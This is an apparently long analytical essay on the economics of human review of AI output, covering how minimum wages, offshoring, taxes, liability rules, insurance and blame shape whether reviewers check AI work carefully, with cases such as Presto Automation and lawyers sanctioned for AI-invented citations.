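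Economists still disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment. California raised the minimum to $20 an hour for workers at large fast-food chains in April 2024. *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage* reports that pay rose by about 7%, but some of its estimates of the employment effect are positive and others negative. A study led by Jeffrey Clemens instead found a 2.7% fall in fast-food employment, according to a critical article in The Sling. Even a perfect employment count wouldn't show whether oversight had declined, because a restaurant could keep all its workers but reassign the one who checked the AI's orders to cooking.

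### Which reviewers does a wage floor affect?

Self-checkout attendants, content moderators who review automated flags and people who monitor cameras remotely often earn little more than the local minimum wage. Doctors, lawyers and engineers earn several times as much. Raising the minimum from $15 to $20 therefore makes an attendant up to a third more expensive but has no direct effect on the cost of a radiologist. Workers who earn slightly more than the new minimum often get a raise too, as Nain and Wang point out, but the effect doesn't reach far up the pay scale.

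A higher minimum wage can affect professionals indirectly, by making them cheaper relative to low-paid staff. A warehouse that employs five people at the minimum wage to watch its robots might replace them with alarm software and one technician. Four fewer people would then be watching, but it's unclear whether the robots would get less oversight, because the technician may understand the faults better than the five did but have too little time to look for them.

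If professional wages rise for other reasons, firms may cut back on automation rather than review. In the patent study by Hémous and colleagues, expensive skilled labor discouraged automation, probably because skilled people install and run the machines. A hospital might put off buying an AI system if it needs costly specialists to check the results. But AI can also do much of the specialists' work, which factory machinery couldn't, so high salaries could just as well make AI more attractive. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the patent researchers call for more work on how high-skill wages affect AI.

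Higher pay might also make low-paid reviewers better at the job. In a theory by Shapiro and Stiglitz, people work harder when they have more to lose by being fired. Suppose that at $20 an hour the background-report company's clerk catches 90% of mistakes instead of 70%. The six-minute check then saves the company $2.25 and costs $2.00, a net gain of 25 cents, the same as at the old wage of $15. It also prevents $9 of harm to applicants per report instead of $7. This only works if the company can tell a careful clerk from a careless one, and nobody has measured how much a raise improves the review of AI output.

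Automation may also change wages. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), wages fall as firms automate, and if they fall almost to the cost of AI, automation stops being worthwhile. Human checks would become cheap well before that point. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) offers some support for this, finding a negative association between automation and wages across countries. But Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate from data on 12 industrialized countries that further automation should raise wages. Reviewers could therefore become cheaper or more expensive as AI spreads, even if the minimum wage doesn't change.

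### Shorter checks and more machines per person

A firm that finds reviewers too expensive can give each case less time instead of dropping the check entirely. Suppose the clerk's search works as in Lijo's model and would find 70% of mistakes in six minutes. The company's most profitable check then lasts about three and a half minutes at $15 an hour and two minutes at $20. The share of mistakes caught falls from about 50% to 34%, but anyone who only asked whether a human had reviewed the report would miss the decline. The check wouldn't disappear until the wage passed $30.

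The firm can also have each person watch more machines. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks and other goods in Japanese convenience stores. The robots work by themselves, while employees of another company, Astro Robotics, watch them from Manila and take over when something goes wrong. One operator may watch up to 50 robots, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*.

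Having each operator watch more machines saves money in proportion, but the risk grows faster. Suppose each robot needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. With 10 robots, two or more will need help at once about 0.4% of the time. With 50 robots, this happens about 9% of the time, more than 20 times as often. The risk is much greater if a network fault or software update stops many robots together. A dropped can can stay on the floor until the operator is free, but the same staffing would be dangerous for machines that can hurt people while waiting for help. Remote assistance for robotaxis also has this problem.

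### Checks from Manila

Astro Robotics' operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. For a 40-hour week, that's roughly $1.40 to $1.80 an hour. About 60 of them monitor the machines and step in about 4% of the time. The robots are in more than 300 stores and are monitored around the clock, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Japan has a shortage of workers, so it isn't clear how much of this monitoring would otherwise have been done there. The operators' work is also being used to train robots that would need no operators, so the job may not last.

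Some New York restaurants have moved cashier jobs abroad. *Outsourcing founder explains why a Manhattan restaurant uses a staffing firm* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes cashiers in the Philippines who greet customers by video call. The city's minimum wage was about $16 an hour at the time. Job advertisements for the same firm, Happy Cashier, offered 112 pesos ($1.98) an hour plus possible tips and bonuses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Virtual cashier ‘zooming in’ from Philippines at New York City restaurant*. Restaurants can therefore staff even the counter for less than the local minimum wage, though these cashiers serve customers rather than review an AI.

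Presto Automation combined offshore labor with AI. It sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders and pitched it to restaurants that wanted relief from rising wages, according to The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023). Presto told investors that the system eliminated human order taking, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that this was false. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

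According to Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), people also supervised the other 30% of orders and could correct them. Its workers were therefore in the loop for most orders and on the loop for the rest. Presto later tested a version without them. According to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's chief executive argued that the workers stepped in too often and kept the AI from learning from unusual orders. The company warned restaurants that the system would probably perform worse at first. Low wages evidently don't protect reviewers from removal, because a firm may have other reasons to remove them.

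Still, offshoring can preserve a check that would otherwise be too expensive. If the background-report company could hire an equally good clerk abroad for $2 an hour, six minutes of review would cost $0.20, and the company would gain $1.55 per report. The check would remain worthwhile until the AI's error rate fell below about 0.06%, compared with 0.57% for a clerk on $20 an hour. In that case, a higher minimum wage at home could even lead to more review, though local clerks would lose their jobs.

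The company may also prefer a much worse check. An offshore clerk who earns $2 an hour and catches only 20% of mistakes is worth $0.30 per report to the company, slightly more than the $0.25 it gains from a local clerk who earns $15 and catches 70%. Yet the offshore clerk prevents only $2 of harm per report, compared with $7 for the local clerk. An offshore clerk could be just as good as a local one, but may not know how American courts label their records or have access to all of them. A company that pays for only a quarter of the harm has little reason to find out how good the offshore clerk is.

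### Payroll taxes and write-offs

Payroll taxes also add to the cost of a reviewer. An American employer pays 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most wages, so a clerk on $20 an hour costs at least $21.53. With these taxes included, the careful check in the background-report example pays for itself only at wages up to about $16.26, down from $17.50. The company pays no such tax on an AI subscription, and generally none on a contractor who works in Manila.

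Economists usually expect workers to bear much of a payroll tax in the long run, because employers offer lower wages to make up for it. An employer can't do this with somebody who already earns the legal minimum. Payroll taxes are therefore most likely to discourage review by minimum-wage workers, which the minimum wage also makes more expensive. They matter less for review by doctors and lawyers, partly because the Social Security tax stops above a yearly earnings limit.

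Since 2025, American firms have again been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment and off-the-shelf software in the year they start using it. They can deduct wages immediately too, so $1,000 spent on a reviewer reduces taxable profit by the same amount as $1,000 spent on software. People often say the write-off makes the tax code favor machines, but it only removes a disadvantage equipment had when firms had to spread the deduction over several years. Firms that borrow to buy equipment can often deduct the interest as well, and that does favor machines.

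These differences are small next to the price gap between people and software. A six-minute check at $20 an hour costs $2 in wages and about 15 cents in payroll tax, while an AI checker might cost a cent in total. Changing the tax would mostly affect human checks that are close to breaking even.

### How to measure the effect

A useful study would need a record of each review showing how long the reviewer looked at the case, whether they changed the outcome, what they earned and where they worked. It would also need the version of the AI, because a firm that installs a better model in the same month as a wage increase might cut review solely because the model improved. Companies that run content moderation or remote monitoring probably have much of this data already.

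Researchers could then compare how workplaces changed after a minimum-wage increase, based on how many of their reviewers had earned less than the new minimum. Akgunduz and colleagues did much the same with Turkish factories. To measure the catch rate, the firm would have to plant known errors at random, because ordinary approval records can't show which mistakes the reviewer missed. The software-engineering records that Chen and Stratton used are detailed enough to show changes in review, but few software engineers earn close to the minimum wage.

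California's fast-food wage law might offer a good test, because it covers only chains with at least 60 US locations. Researchers could compare how often staff correct an AI's orders in covered and smaller chains, before and after the April 2024 wage increase. They would also have to count workers abroad. Presto Automation reported that its system handled 85% of orders without restaurant staff taking over, at a time when offshore workers were entering most or all of those orders.

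## Does it matter whether the developer or the deployer is liable?

In an ideal market, it wouldn't matter much. Suppose an AI tool does $3 of harm per use on average. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it charges $3 more, and if the deployer has to pay, it offers $3 less. The deployer bears the cost in both cases, and the two firms can agree on whatever mix of better software and human checking is cheapest. But this requires the deployer to know how accurate the tool is, and the developer to know whether the deployer's staff really check its output, and usually neither does. Economists who account for this find that who is liable matters a great deal, but they disagree about who it should be.

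### An architect and an AI tool

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as an architect, who can take a safe or a risky action, gets advice from an AI, and can pay to check that advice. The amounts below are the values used to produce one of the paper's charts, treated here as thousands of dollars.

The architect can use a proven roof design or an innovative one that earns $4,000 more. On 30% of sites, the innovative roof fails, which does $20,000 of damage to other people and costs the architect $4,000 in reputation. Choosing it without knowing whether it will fail on the site loses $3,200 on average ($4,000 minus 30% of $24,000), so an architect who can't tell should use the proven design.

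An AI tool then recommends a design. If its information is sound, the recommendation is right. If it hallucinates, or presents something false as fact, the recommendation is right only half the time. The architect can spend $200 on a check that exposes 80% of hallucinations.

When the architect is liable for the damage, the architect bears all the costs, so the architect's best choice is also the best choice for society. A hallucinated recommendation contains no information about the site, so following one to choose the innovative roof loses $3,200 on average, the same as choosing that roof blindly. When the tool recommends the innovative roof, the check is worth its $200 if the chance of a hallucination is above about 8%.

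If the developer is liable whenever the architect follows the tool's advice, the architect risks only the $4,000 of reputation and gains $2,800 on average by following even a hallucinated recommendation. A check can't change the architect's decision, so the architect doesn't pay for one.

Reputation can partly replace liability as a reason to check the AI's recommendations. If a failed roof cost the architect $16,000 in lost business, following a hallucinated recommendation would cost the architect $800 on average, even if the developer paid for the damage. Checking would then be worthwhile when the chance of a hallucination was above 31%, compared with 4% if the architect were also liable. Reputation gives less incentive to a company whose mistakes mostly hurt strangers, such as the one that compiles background reports.

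So far, making the architect liable seems best. But the developer then has no reason to improve the tool, because architects can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable and nobody checks the designs, cutting the tool's hallucination rate by one percentage point saves the developer $30 per design. If architects catch 80% of hallucinations, the same improvement saves only $6, so better human checking can lead to a less accurate AI.

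Which rule is better depends on how good the tool would be without extra investment. Under the cost curve behind the chart, developer liability gives the larger total gain once the tool is sound about 65% of the time, which makes it right about 83% of the time. Below that level, architect liability is better because checking prevents so much damage. The threshold depends on the invented amounts, but De Chiara and colleagues show that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough.

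Switching liability to the developer is better overall, but it also ends some useful human checks. At 65%, a liable developer improves the tool until it is sound about 76% of the time. A check at that level would still benefit society on balance, but no architect makes one.

### Liability that depends on a check

Under a conditional rule, the architect pays for the damage unless the architect checked the recommendation, in which case the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule leads to too much checking, and that its value depends on what a court can see.

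If the court can see only that a check took place, it is worthwhile for the architect to spend $200 on one to avoid a possible $20,000 bill whenever the chance of a failed roof is above 1%. But an architect who finds a hallucination will go ahead anyway, because the developer now pays for the damage. The sign-off is then nominal, even though the architect has paid for a full check. If the court can also see what the check found, an architect who finds a hallucination chooses the proven design. The useful record is therefore one that shows what the check found, which a signature or a login time doesn't.

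The conditional rule has a further problem with very accurate tools. Architects stop checking them and accept the small risk of having to pay. The developer is then never liable and has no reason to improve the tool, so ordinary developer liability works better once tools are that accurate.

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a similar rule for robots and are more optimistic about it. A careless operator pays for an accident, a victim who was the only careless party bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful. Operators take care to escape liability. The manufacturer pays for the accidents that careful people couldn't prevent, so it has a reason to make the robot safer. Careful operators may still use the robot too much because they never pay for its accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could cover the cost of those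 accidents by charging for each use, such as each operation by a surgical robot.

The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different things about courts. Guerra and colleagues assume that a court knows how much care is worth taking and can see whether the operator took it. Under the conditional rule, the court asks only whether the expert checked, even when checking was not worthwhile. Real courts probably fall in between. They can hear expert testimony about normal practice, but they may have only an approval log to show what a particular reviewer did. Guerra and colleagues also exclude robots that work without human control, because those robots have no operator whose care a court could judge.

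### Users who trust too much or stop watching

The architect in the first model correctly guesses how accurate the tool is. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask what happens if users overestimate an AI's accuracy. When users judge it correctly, making them fully liable gives the best result in their model, because users pay more for an AI that is less likely to expose them to liability.

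A user who overestimates an AI's accuracy checks too little, even when fully liable. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its user believes the figure is 95%. The user expects half as many errors as there really are, and so puts in only as much effort as a well-informed user who had to pay for half the harm. If the AI improves to 98% and the user believes 99.5%, the effort matches that of a well-informed user who had to pay for a quarter. Overconfidence can therefore matter more as AI gets better, even if the gap between believed and actual accuracy shrinks.

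Shifting some liability to the developer makes users even less careful, but it can help indirectly. If users' trust rises faster than accuracy, they overpay for accuracy and the developer provides too much. Liability would then lead the developer to make the AI less accurate, which could make users think harder. If trust rises more slowly than accuracy, the developer provides too little, and liability could move accuracy in either direction. A legislature would have trouble telling which case applied. Telling users the real error rate would be simpler, though Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a developer without competitors has no reason to do so.

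Attention is a different problem. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), the same two economists study systems that work alone until they need a person to intervene, such as partly self-driving cars. As the system handles more situations, its user pays less attention and does worse when needed. They give this example, in which the last column adds the cost of development to the expected cost of interventions and harm:

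| System | Chance that the user must intervene | Cost of intervening | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Less autonomous AI | 60% | 40 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| More autonomous AI | 20% | 40 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The more autonomous system is best for society, even though each intervention goes worse. A developer that isn't liable earns more from the less autonomous one, which is cheaper to build. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it earns more from the more autonomous one. But a quarter of users don't realize that their inattention can cause harm, so they don't value having the developer pay for it. The developer earns slightly more by raising its price and selling only to the other three-quarters. A quarter of people then go without the AI, which brings the total cost to society to 48, compared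 with 41 if everyone used the less autonomous system.

### When paying for the harm isn't enough

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, argue that the law should sometimes make a company pay for more than the harm it caused, which never happens in the models so far. AI products may carry a small risk of harm so large that no company could pay for it, so developers give the AI too much autonomy. Raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can correct this, even if it reduces spending on research.

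Suppose each use of a system causes $10 of ordinary harm on average and $5 of expected catastrophic harm that the developer could never pay for. Charging the developer $15 for the ordinary harm would make its expected bill equal the total expected harm, but wouldn't reward research that reduced only the catastrophic risk, because the bill would stay at $15. This may be why Chen and Hua conclude, in the version for *The Economic Journal*, that regulation can work better than liability for extreme risks. In a seminar summary of the model, Hua (2024) adds that the best level of liability for an AI differs from that for a human user even when the two cause identical losses.

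The following table compares the assumptions that lead to these conclusions.

| Model | Main assumption | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| De Chiara and colleagues | The expert can't see the developer's investment in accuracy | The expert at first, then the developer once AI is reliable enough |
| Obidzinski and Oytana, automation bias | The user responds to accuracy but overestimates it | The user if unbiased, perhaps both if biased |
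| Obidzinski and Oytana, inattention | The user pays less attention as autonomy rises | Both, in shares that balance autonomy against wider use |
| Guerra and colleagues | Courts can judge how careful the operator was | A careless operator, otherwise the manufacturer |
| Chen and Hua | The developer can't pay for the worst harm | The developer, for more than the ordinary harm |

The most important disagreement is about whether buyers can see how accurate an AI is. When De Chiara and colleagues assume buyers can, the case for developer liability disappears. Architects pay more for a better tool, so the developer invests in making one, and holding the architect fully liable gives the best possible result. Public accuracy tests that covered the deployer's own kind of work would therefore strengthen the case for deployer liability, which also favors human checking.

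None of these models is based on data from real reviewers, so they are most useful for showing which facts a legislature would need. They also simplify the supply chain, which for an AI agent can include data providers, model providers, application developers and the makers of the tools it uses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, exempting any of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in safety. Even in a two-party model of medical AI, *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds that increasing physicians' liability can turn overuse of AI into underuse and then back into overuse.

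### Europe strengthens one side

European law is moving toward developer liability. The revised Product Liability Directive updates rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, but few had done so by late summer. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the directive directly against a company, because a directive binds only governments until national law puts it into effect.

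The directive makes it easier to win a case against a developer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarizes the main changes: companies have to disclose evidence, and courts can presume that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

A deployer can also be liable as a developer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, even if another company built the underlying model. The directive excludes financial losses, so it doesn't help JPMorgan's customers, who ActuIA reports must bear the losses from the bank's AI agent.

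For a deployer that simply uses an AI product, the incentive to check it comes mostly from national negligence law. According to De Chiara and colleagues, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators. That would have strengthened the incentive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The EU has therefore given developers a stronger reason to make AI accurate without giving deployers a matching reason to check it.

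Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a renewed approach in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split. A Green member who favored such rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works better for accuracy than for oversight, because the owner of a phone charger isn't expected to supervise it.

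The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel, considers it highly likely that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the panel added that much would depend on the supervision that somebody exercised "or should have" exercised. On that view, a deployer can't escape liability just by removing the human reviewer.

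### American courts have several routes

An injured person in the United States can argue that a company was careless, that its product was defective, or that the company broke a specific law. Some states, including Colorado, have passed such laws.

Product liability depends on whether software counts as a product. *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2025) notes that courts are only starting to decide whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the injured person usually has to prove negligence. An article in Lawfare favors product liability because that approach lets a court examine the AI itself instead of the developer's often opaque practices.

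In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), Geistfeld proposes asking whether an AI safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. Developers would then not be liable for every failure of a safety feature. But warnings can also shift checking to the user. Many developers already tell users that their AI makes mistakes and that they should verify its answers. If courts treated that as an adequate warning, a deployer would have more reason to check the answers, or at least to record that it had checked them.

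Negligence law could also become stricter. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, under which the way a product failed can be evidence of a defect. The injured person would then need less evidence about how the developer trained and tested its model. Ramakrishnan also wants negligence law to cover some economic and emotional injuries, such as those caused by an AI that behaves much like a human wrongdoer.

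### Contracts move the bill

Whatever rule a court applies, the developer and the deployer can often agree on who finally pays. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, says developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test the models. The American law it proposes would treat these models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

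If the group is right about the contracts, many deployers already face something close to the rule in which the architect pays. De Chiara and colleagues' model supports the group's concern that developers then invest too little in accuracy. But the same contracts give deployers a stronger reason to check the output, so a law that shifted liability back to developers might need a separate rule to keep deployers checking.

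Some contracts instead make the developer cover the deployer's liability. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to invest in avoiding infringement, because otherwise it will have to pay for the claims. But many product liability laws, including the EU directive, stop companies from using contracts to avoid what they owe to injured people.

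### When the liable firm has no money

If a firm can't pay for the harm its AI might cause, liability gives it little reason to check the AI's work. For example, a startup with $1 million in assets might use an AI that could do $50 million of harm. The problem is worst where oversight matters most, because a given firm can pay a smaller share of a larger harm.

One solution is to make the developer pay whatever the deployer can't. According to Obidzinski and Oytana, Hay and Spier proposed this for dangerous products in 2005. In the startup's case, the developer would owe the remaining $49 million, which would give it a reason to charge more to deployers without good reviewers, or to refuse to supply them. But the developer would have to find out whether the deployer's review was real, and a developer with few assets would have no more reason to care than the deployer.

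Bauer cites work by Che and Spier showing that a company may also arrange its financing to shield its assets from claims. When neither the developer nor the deployer can pay, De Chiara and colleagues see a possible need for regulation that applies before any harm occurs, such as a requirement to test the AI or employ competent reviewers.

### Do insurers ask for a human?

Insurance can substitute for assets that a firm doesn't have, and an insurer that charges less for careful work gives the firm a reason to be careful. But exclusions introduced in January 2026 let insurers leave claims related to generative AI out of a policy. In Bauer's model, a provider subject to these exclusions can pay only as much as its own capital. If a small engineering firm has $500,000 of its own and $5 million of insurance, an exclusion cuts the money available for AI-related claims by more than 90%.

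Insurers may write such exclusions partly because AI errors can come all at once. A faulty update to a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of customers in the same week, and an insurer can't spread that risk as it spreads the risk of house fires. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that a company should be liable for all the harm from its AI only in some cases, depending on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. Financial advice fails Logue's test because a market fall hits everybody's investments together.

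There appears to be no public evidence that insurers commonly require human review before they cover AI work. If they did, the terms would affect how carefully people reviewed it. A discount for every background report that a human approved would give a company another reason to have its clerk sign reports, even after only a glance. An insurer could reward careful review by planting false criminal records in a sample of reports and basing the discount on how many the clerk caught. Planting errors costs money, so insurers might do it only for large clients.

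### Can a promise to pay prove that the reviewer is real?

A client who receives an excellent AI-written report can't tell whether anyone at the firm could have caught a mistake in it. Bauer (2026) argues in *The Institutional Window* that the firm can offer proof that someone could, by promising to pay if the work fails. The promise is cheaper for a firm whose people catch errors, because it pays less often.

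Suppose the AI fails on 10% of jobs. At one firm, people catch 80% of these failures, and at another, only 10%. Both firms consider promising clients €50,000 for each failure that reaches them, and clients can prove half of those failures. The promise would cost the first firm an average of €500 per job and the second €2,250. If clients will pay €1,500 more per job for work that comes with the promise, only the first firm gains by offering it.

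The law can make a promise to pay for failures ineffective. Proving a failure may cost more than the promised payment, or the state may take over the liability, as it does for child protection work in Germany. A more general obstacle is that courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the client's actual loss because they regard it as a penalty. Yet a client who can prove a €10,000 loss only half the time needs a promise of €20,000 to break even. In the calibration, Bauer assumes that American courts enforce only the actual loss in business contracts and that British courts enforce about three times as much, with a wide range of uncertainty.

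Bauer checked five occupations in each country and found that a large enough promise was both enforceable and affordable in only two of the ten cases, British software development and British audit. In the other eight, a firm could make failures easier to prove by keeping better logs and audit trails. A smaller promise would then be enough to compensate the client, and the same records would help a court see what a reviewer found.

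In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer argues that courts and markets could also reinforce each other in ways that are hard to reverse. Courts may enforce promises to pay more than actual losses if they see those promises as protecting a legitimate interest in human oversight. But they will see that interest only if firms already use such promises to show their skill. If insurers withdraw and firms can no longer afford the promises, courts may go back to awarding only actual losses, and continue even after insurance returns. Bauer verified the core of the mathematics with a proof checker, but the prediction still depends on how judges behave. Bauer knows of no court that has recognized this interest.

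Both papers use models calibrated to published evidence, so they illustrate what could happen rather than estimate what any law has done. Bauer runs a compliance firm, Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and discloses this in the papers. A business that helps companies document their oversight could benefit if the argument caught on.

Even a skilled firm has to keep its people in practice. Bauer calculates that as AI makes fewer mistakes, people must work through a larger share of cases to maintain their skill. That share reaches 92% in the calibration for radiology. The calculation assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures, though they probably learn from ordinary cases too.

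A harder problem is that the promise covers the result, no matter who or what produced it. A firm that replaced its reviewers with a second AI that caught 80% of failures could make the same €50,000 promise at the same expected cost of €500 per job. Its clients would be just as well protected, but they would be wrong to conclude that a person had checked the work.

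## Does blaming the human reviewer make the review better?

Blaming reviewers gives them a reason to be careful, which should help if they have the time, information and authority to act on an error. The reviewer is often the last person who can prevent the harm, and may be the only one who knows whether the check happened. A clerk who expects to be penalized if a missed mistake in a background report is traced back to them has a reason to spend the full six minutes checking, even when the employer isn't watching.

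In the background-report example, checking a report carefully instead of glancing at it makes it 0.34 percentage points less likely to go out with a mistake. If the clerk would pay $1 to avoid six minutes of careful checking, a penalty of about $300 per missed mistake is enough to make the clerk check carefully, provided every missed mistake is traced to the clerk. If only one in ten is traced, the penalty has to be about $3,000, almost five weeks' pay at $15 an hour.

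Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when the task seems to matter. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, describes experiments by Liel and Zalmanson in which participants picked which of three items was as long as a fourth. People working alone were right about 98% of the time, but those given wrong advice by an AI followed it in about 27% of tasks. They seemed to do better when told that the work served an important purpose, such as making autonomous vehicles safer. Nobody threatened them with a penalty, so the result is better support for explaining why a review matters than for punishing the reviewer.

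Blame can also make reviewers' decisions worse. A clerk who is blamed for missed mistakes but not for false alarms may hold back every unusual report, and some applicants will lose apartments while they wait. In other jobs, it may be safer to agree with the AI. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes social workers who use predictive algorithms. If they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, they are blamed for ignoring the data, but they are also blamed if they follow it and it discriminates. Mock jurors have likewise judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that an AI had flagged.

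### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, this can happen by accident or on purpose. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

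Elish's argument depends on how little control the operator had. Suppose the background-report company requires its clerk to clear 60 reports an hour. If the clerk's search works as in Lijo's model, one minute of checking catches about 18% of mistakes, compared with 70% for six minutes. The threat of a penalty might make the clerk check for the whole minute, but the clerk would still sign reports containing about 82% of the mistakes.

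*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) argues that companies can use a human in the loop as legal protection. If a developer's manual or contract requires a person to supervise the AI, and the person doesn't correct a failure, the developer can argue that the person caused the harm. Tesla's manual, for example, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and never to depend on the car's automatic steering to choose a path. Most lawsuits against Tesla had failed when the paper was written, and Tschider thinks the main reason was that a human was required to correct the car's failures. The defense doesn't always work. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

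Tschider focuses mostly on developers, whose customers often take the blame. Blaming the reviewer protects an employer less, because employers in the United States generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. The background-report company therefore can't defeat an applicant's lawsuit by blaming its own clerk. Mayrhofer notes that German employers are liable only if they were themselves at fault, which the law presumes, and that French rules are stricter. A company can still benefit from blaming an employee, for example by firing the clerk and telling a regulator that it has dealt with the problem. It can also use reviewers it doesn't employ.

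### What a firm gains from a reviewer it can blame

Suppose the background-report company hires its clerk through a contractor for $15 an hour. The company still expects to pay for 25% of the harm from a report that no human has signed, but only 5% if the clerk has signed it, because the company can then pass most claims on to the contractor. The table shows the average amounts per report.

| Type of review | Clerk's pay | Company's liability | Company's total cost | Harm to applicants |
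|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Glance | $0.04 | $0.49 | $0.53 | $9.80 |
| Careful review | $1.50 | $0.15 | $1.65 | $3.00 |

Having someone sign saves the company almost $2 per report, so it keeps the clerk. But replacing the clerk's glance with careful review would cut the company's liability by only 34 cents and add $1.46 in pay. At the same wage and without the contractor, careful review was the cheapest option. Being able to pass on the blame therefore gives the company a reason to keep the clerk, but no reason to give the clerk time for careful review.

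In an ideal market, this trick would fail because the contractor and the clerk would charge for the risk. But the contractor may not know how often the AI is wrong, or may have too few assets to care. A clerk earning $15 an hour is unlikely to negotiate over legal risk and probably can't pay a $2,000 claim. In those cases, the applicant still bears much of the loss.

The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, says that adding a human to a decision shouldn't "serve as a means to deflect accountability". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" people for failures that are often out of their control.

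### Lawyers who sign for fake cases

If blaming the reviewer improves review anywhere, it should do so among lawyers, because they can do most of what the hurried clerk can't. A lawyer who uses AI to write a brief can look up every case it cites, usually decides how long to spend checking them, and can refuse to sign. A lawyer who does sign is personally responsible for the filing.

In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, recalls suspecting that the story would spread and "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. By May 2025, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, contained 116 cases of hallucinated material in court. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had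 2,334 by late November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British count, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

Most of the people in Charlotin's database had no lawyer (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers as of October 12, 2026. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

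The penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of the 587 entries. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204, and some amounts include the other side's legal fees. Another 2026 order required a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in the country (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

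Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes an hour that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. A $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only if it lowers the lawyer's chance of a fine by at least ten percentage points, and for most briefs the reduction would be far smaller. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension are probably stronger deterrents. Vaquill counted 116 entries with a professional sanction. In November 2026, Ohio's highest court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely over four invented cases and other ethical violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

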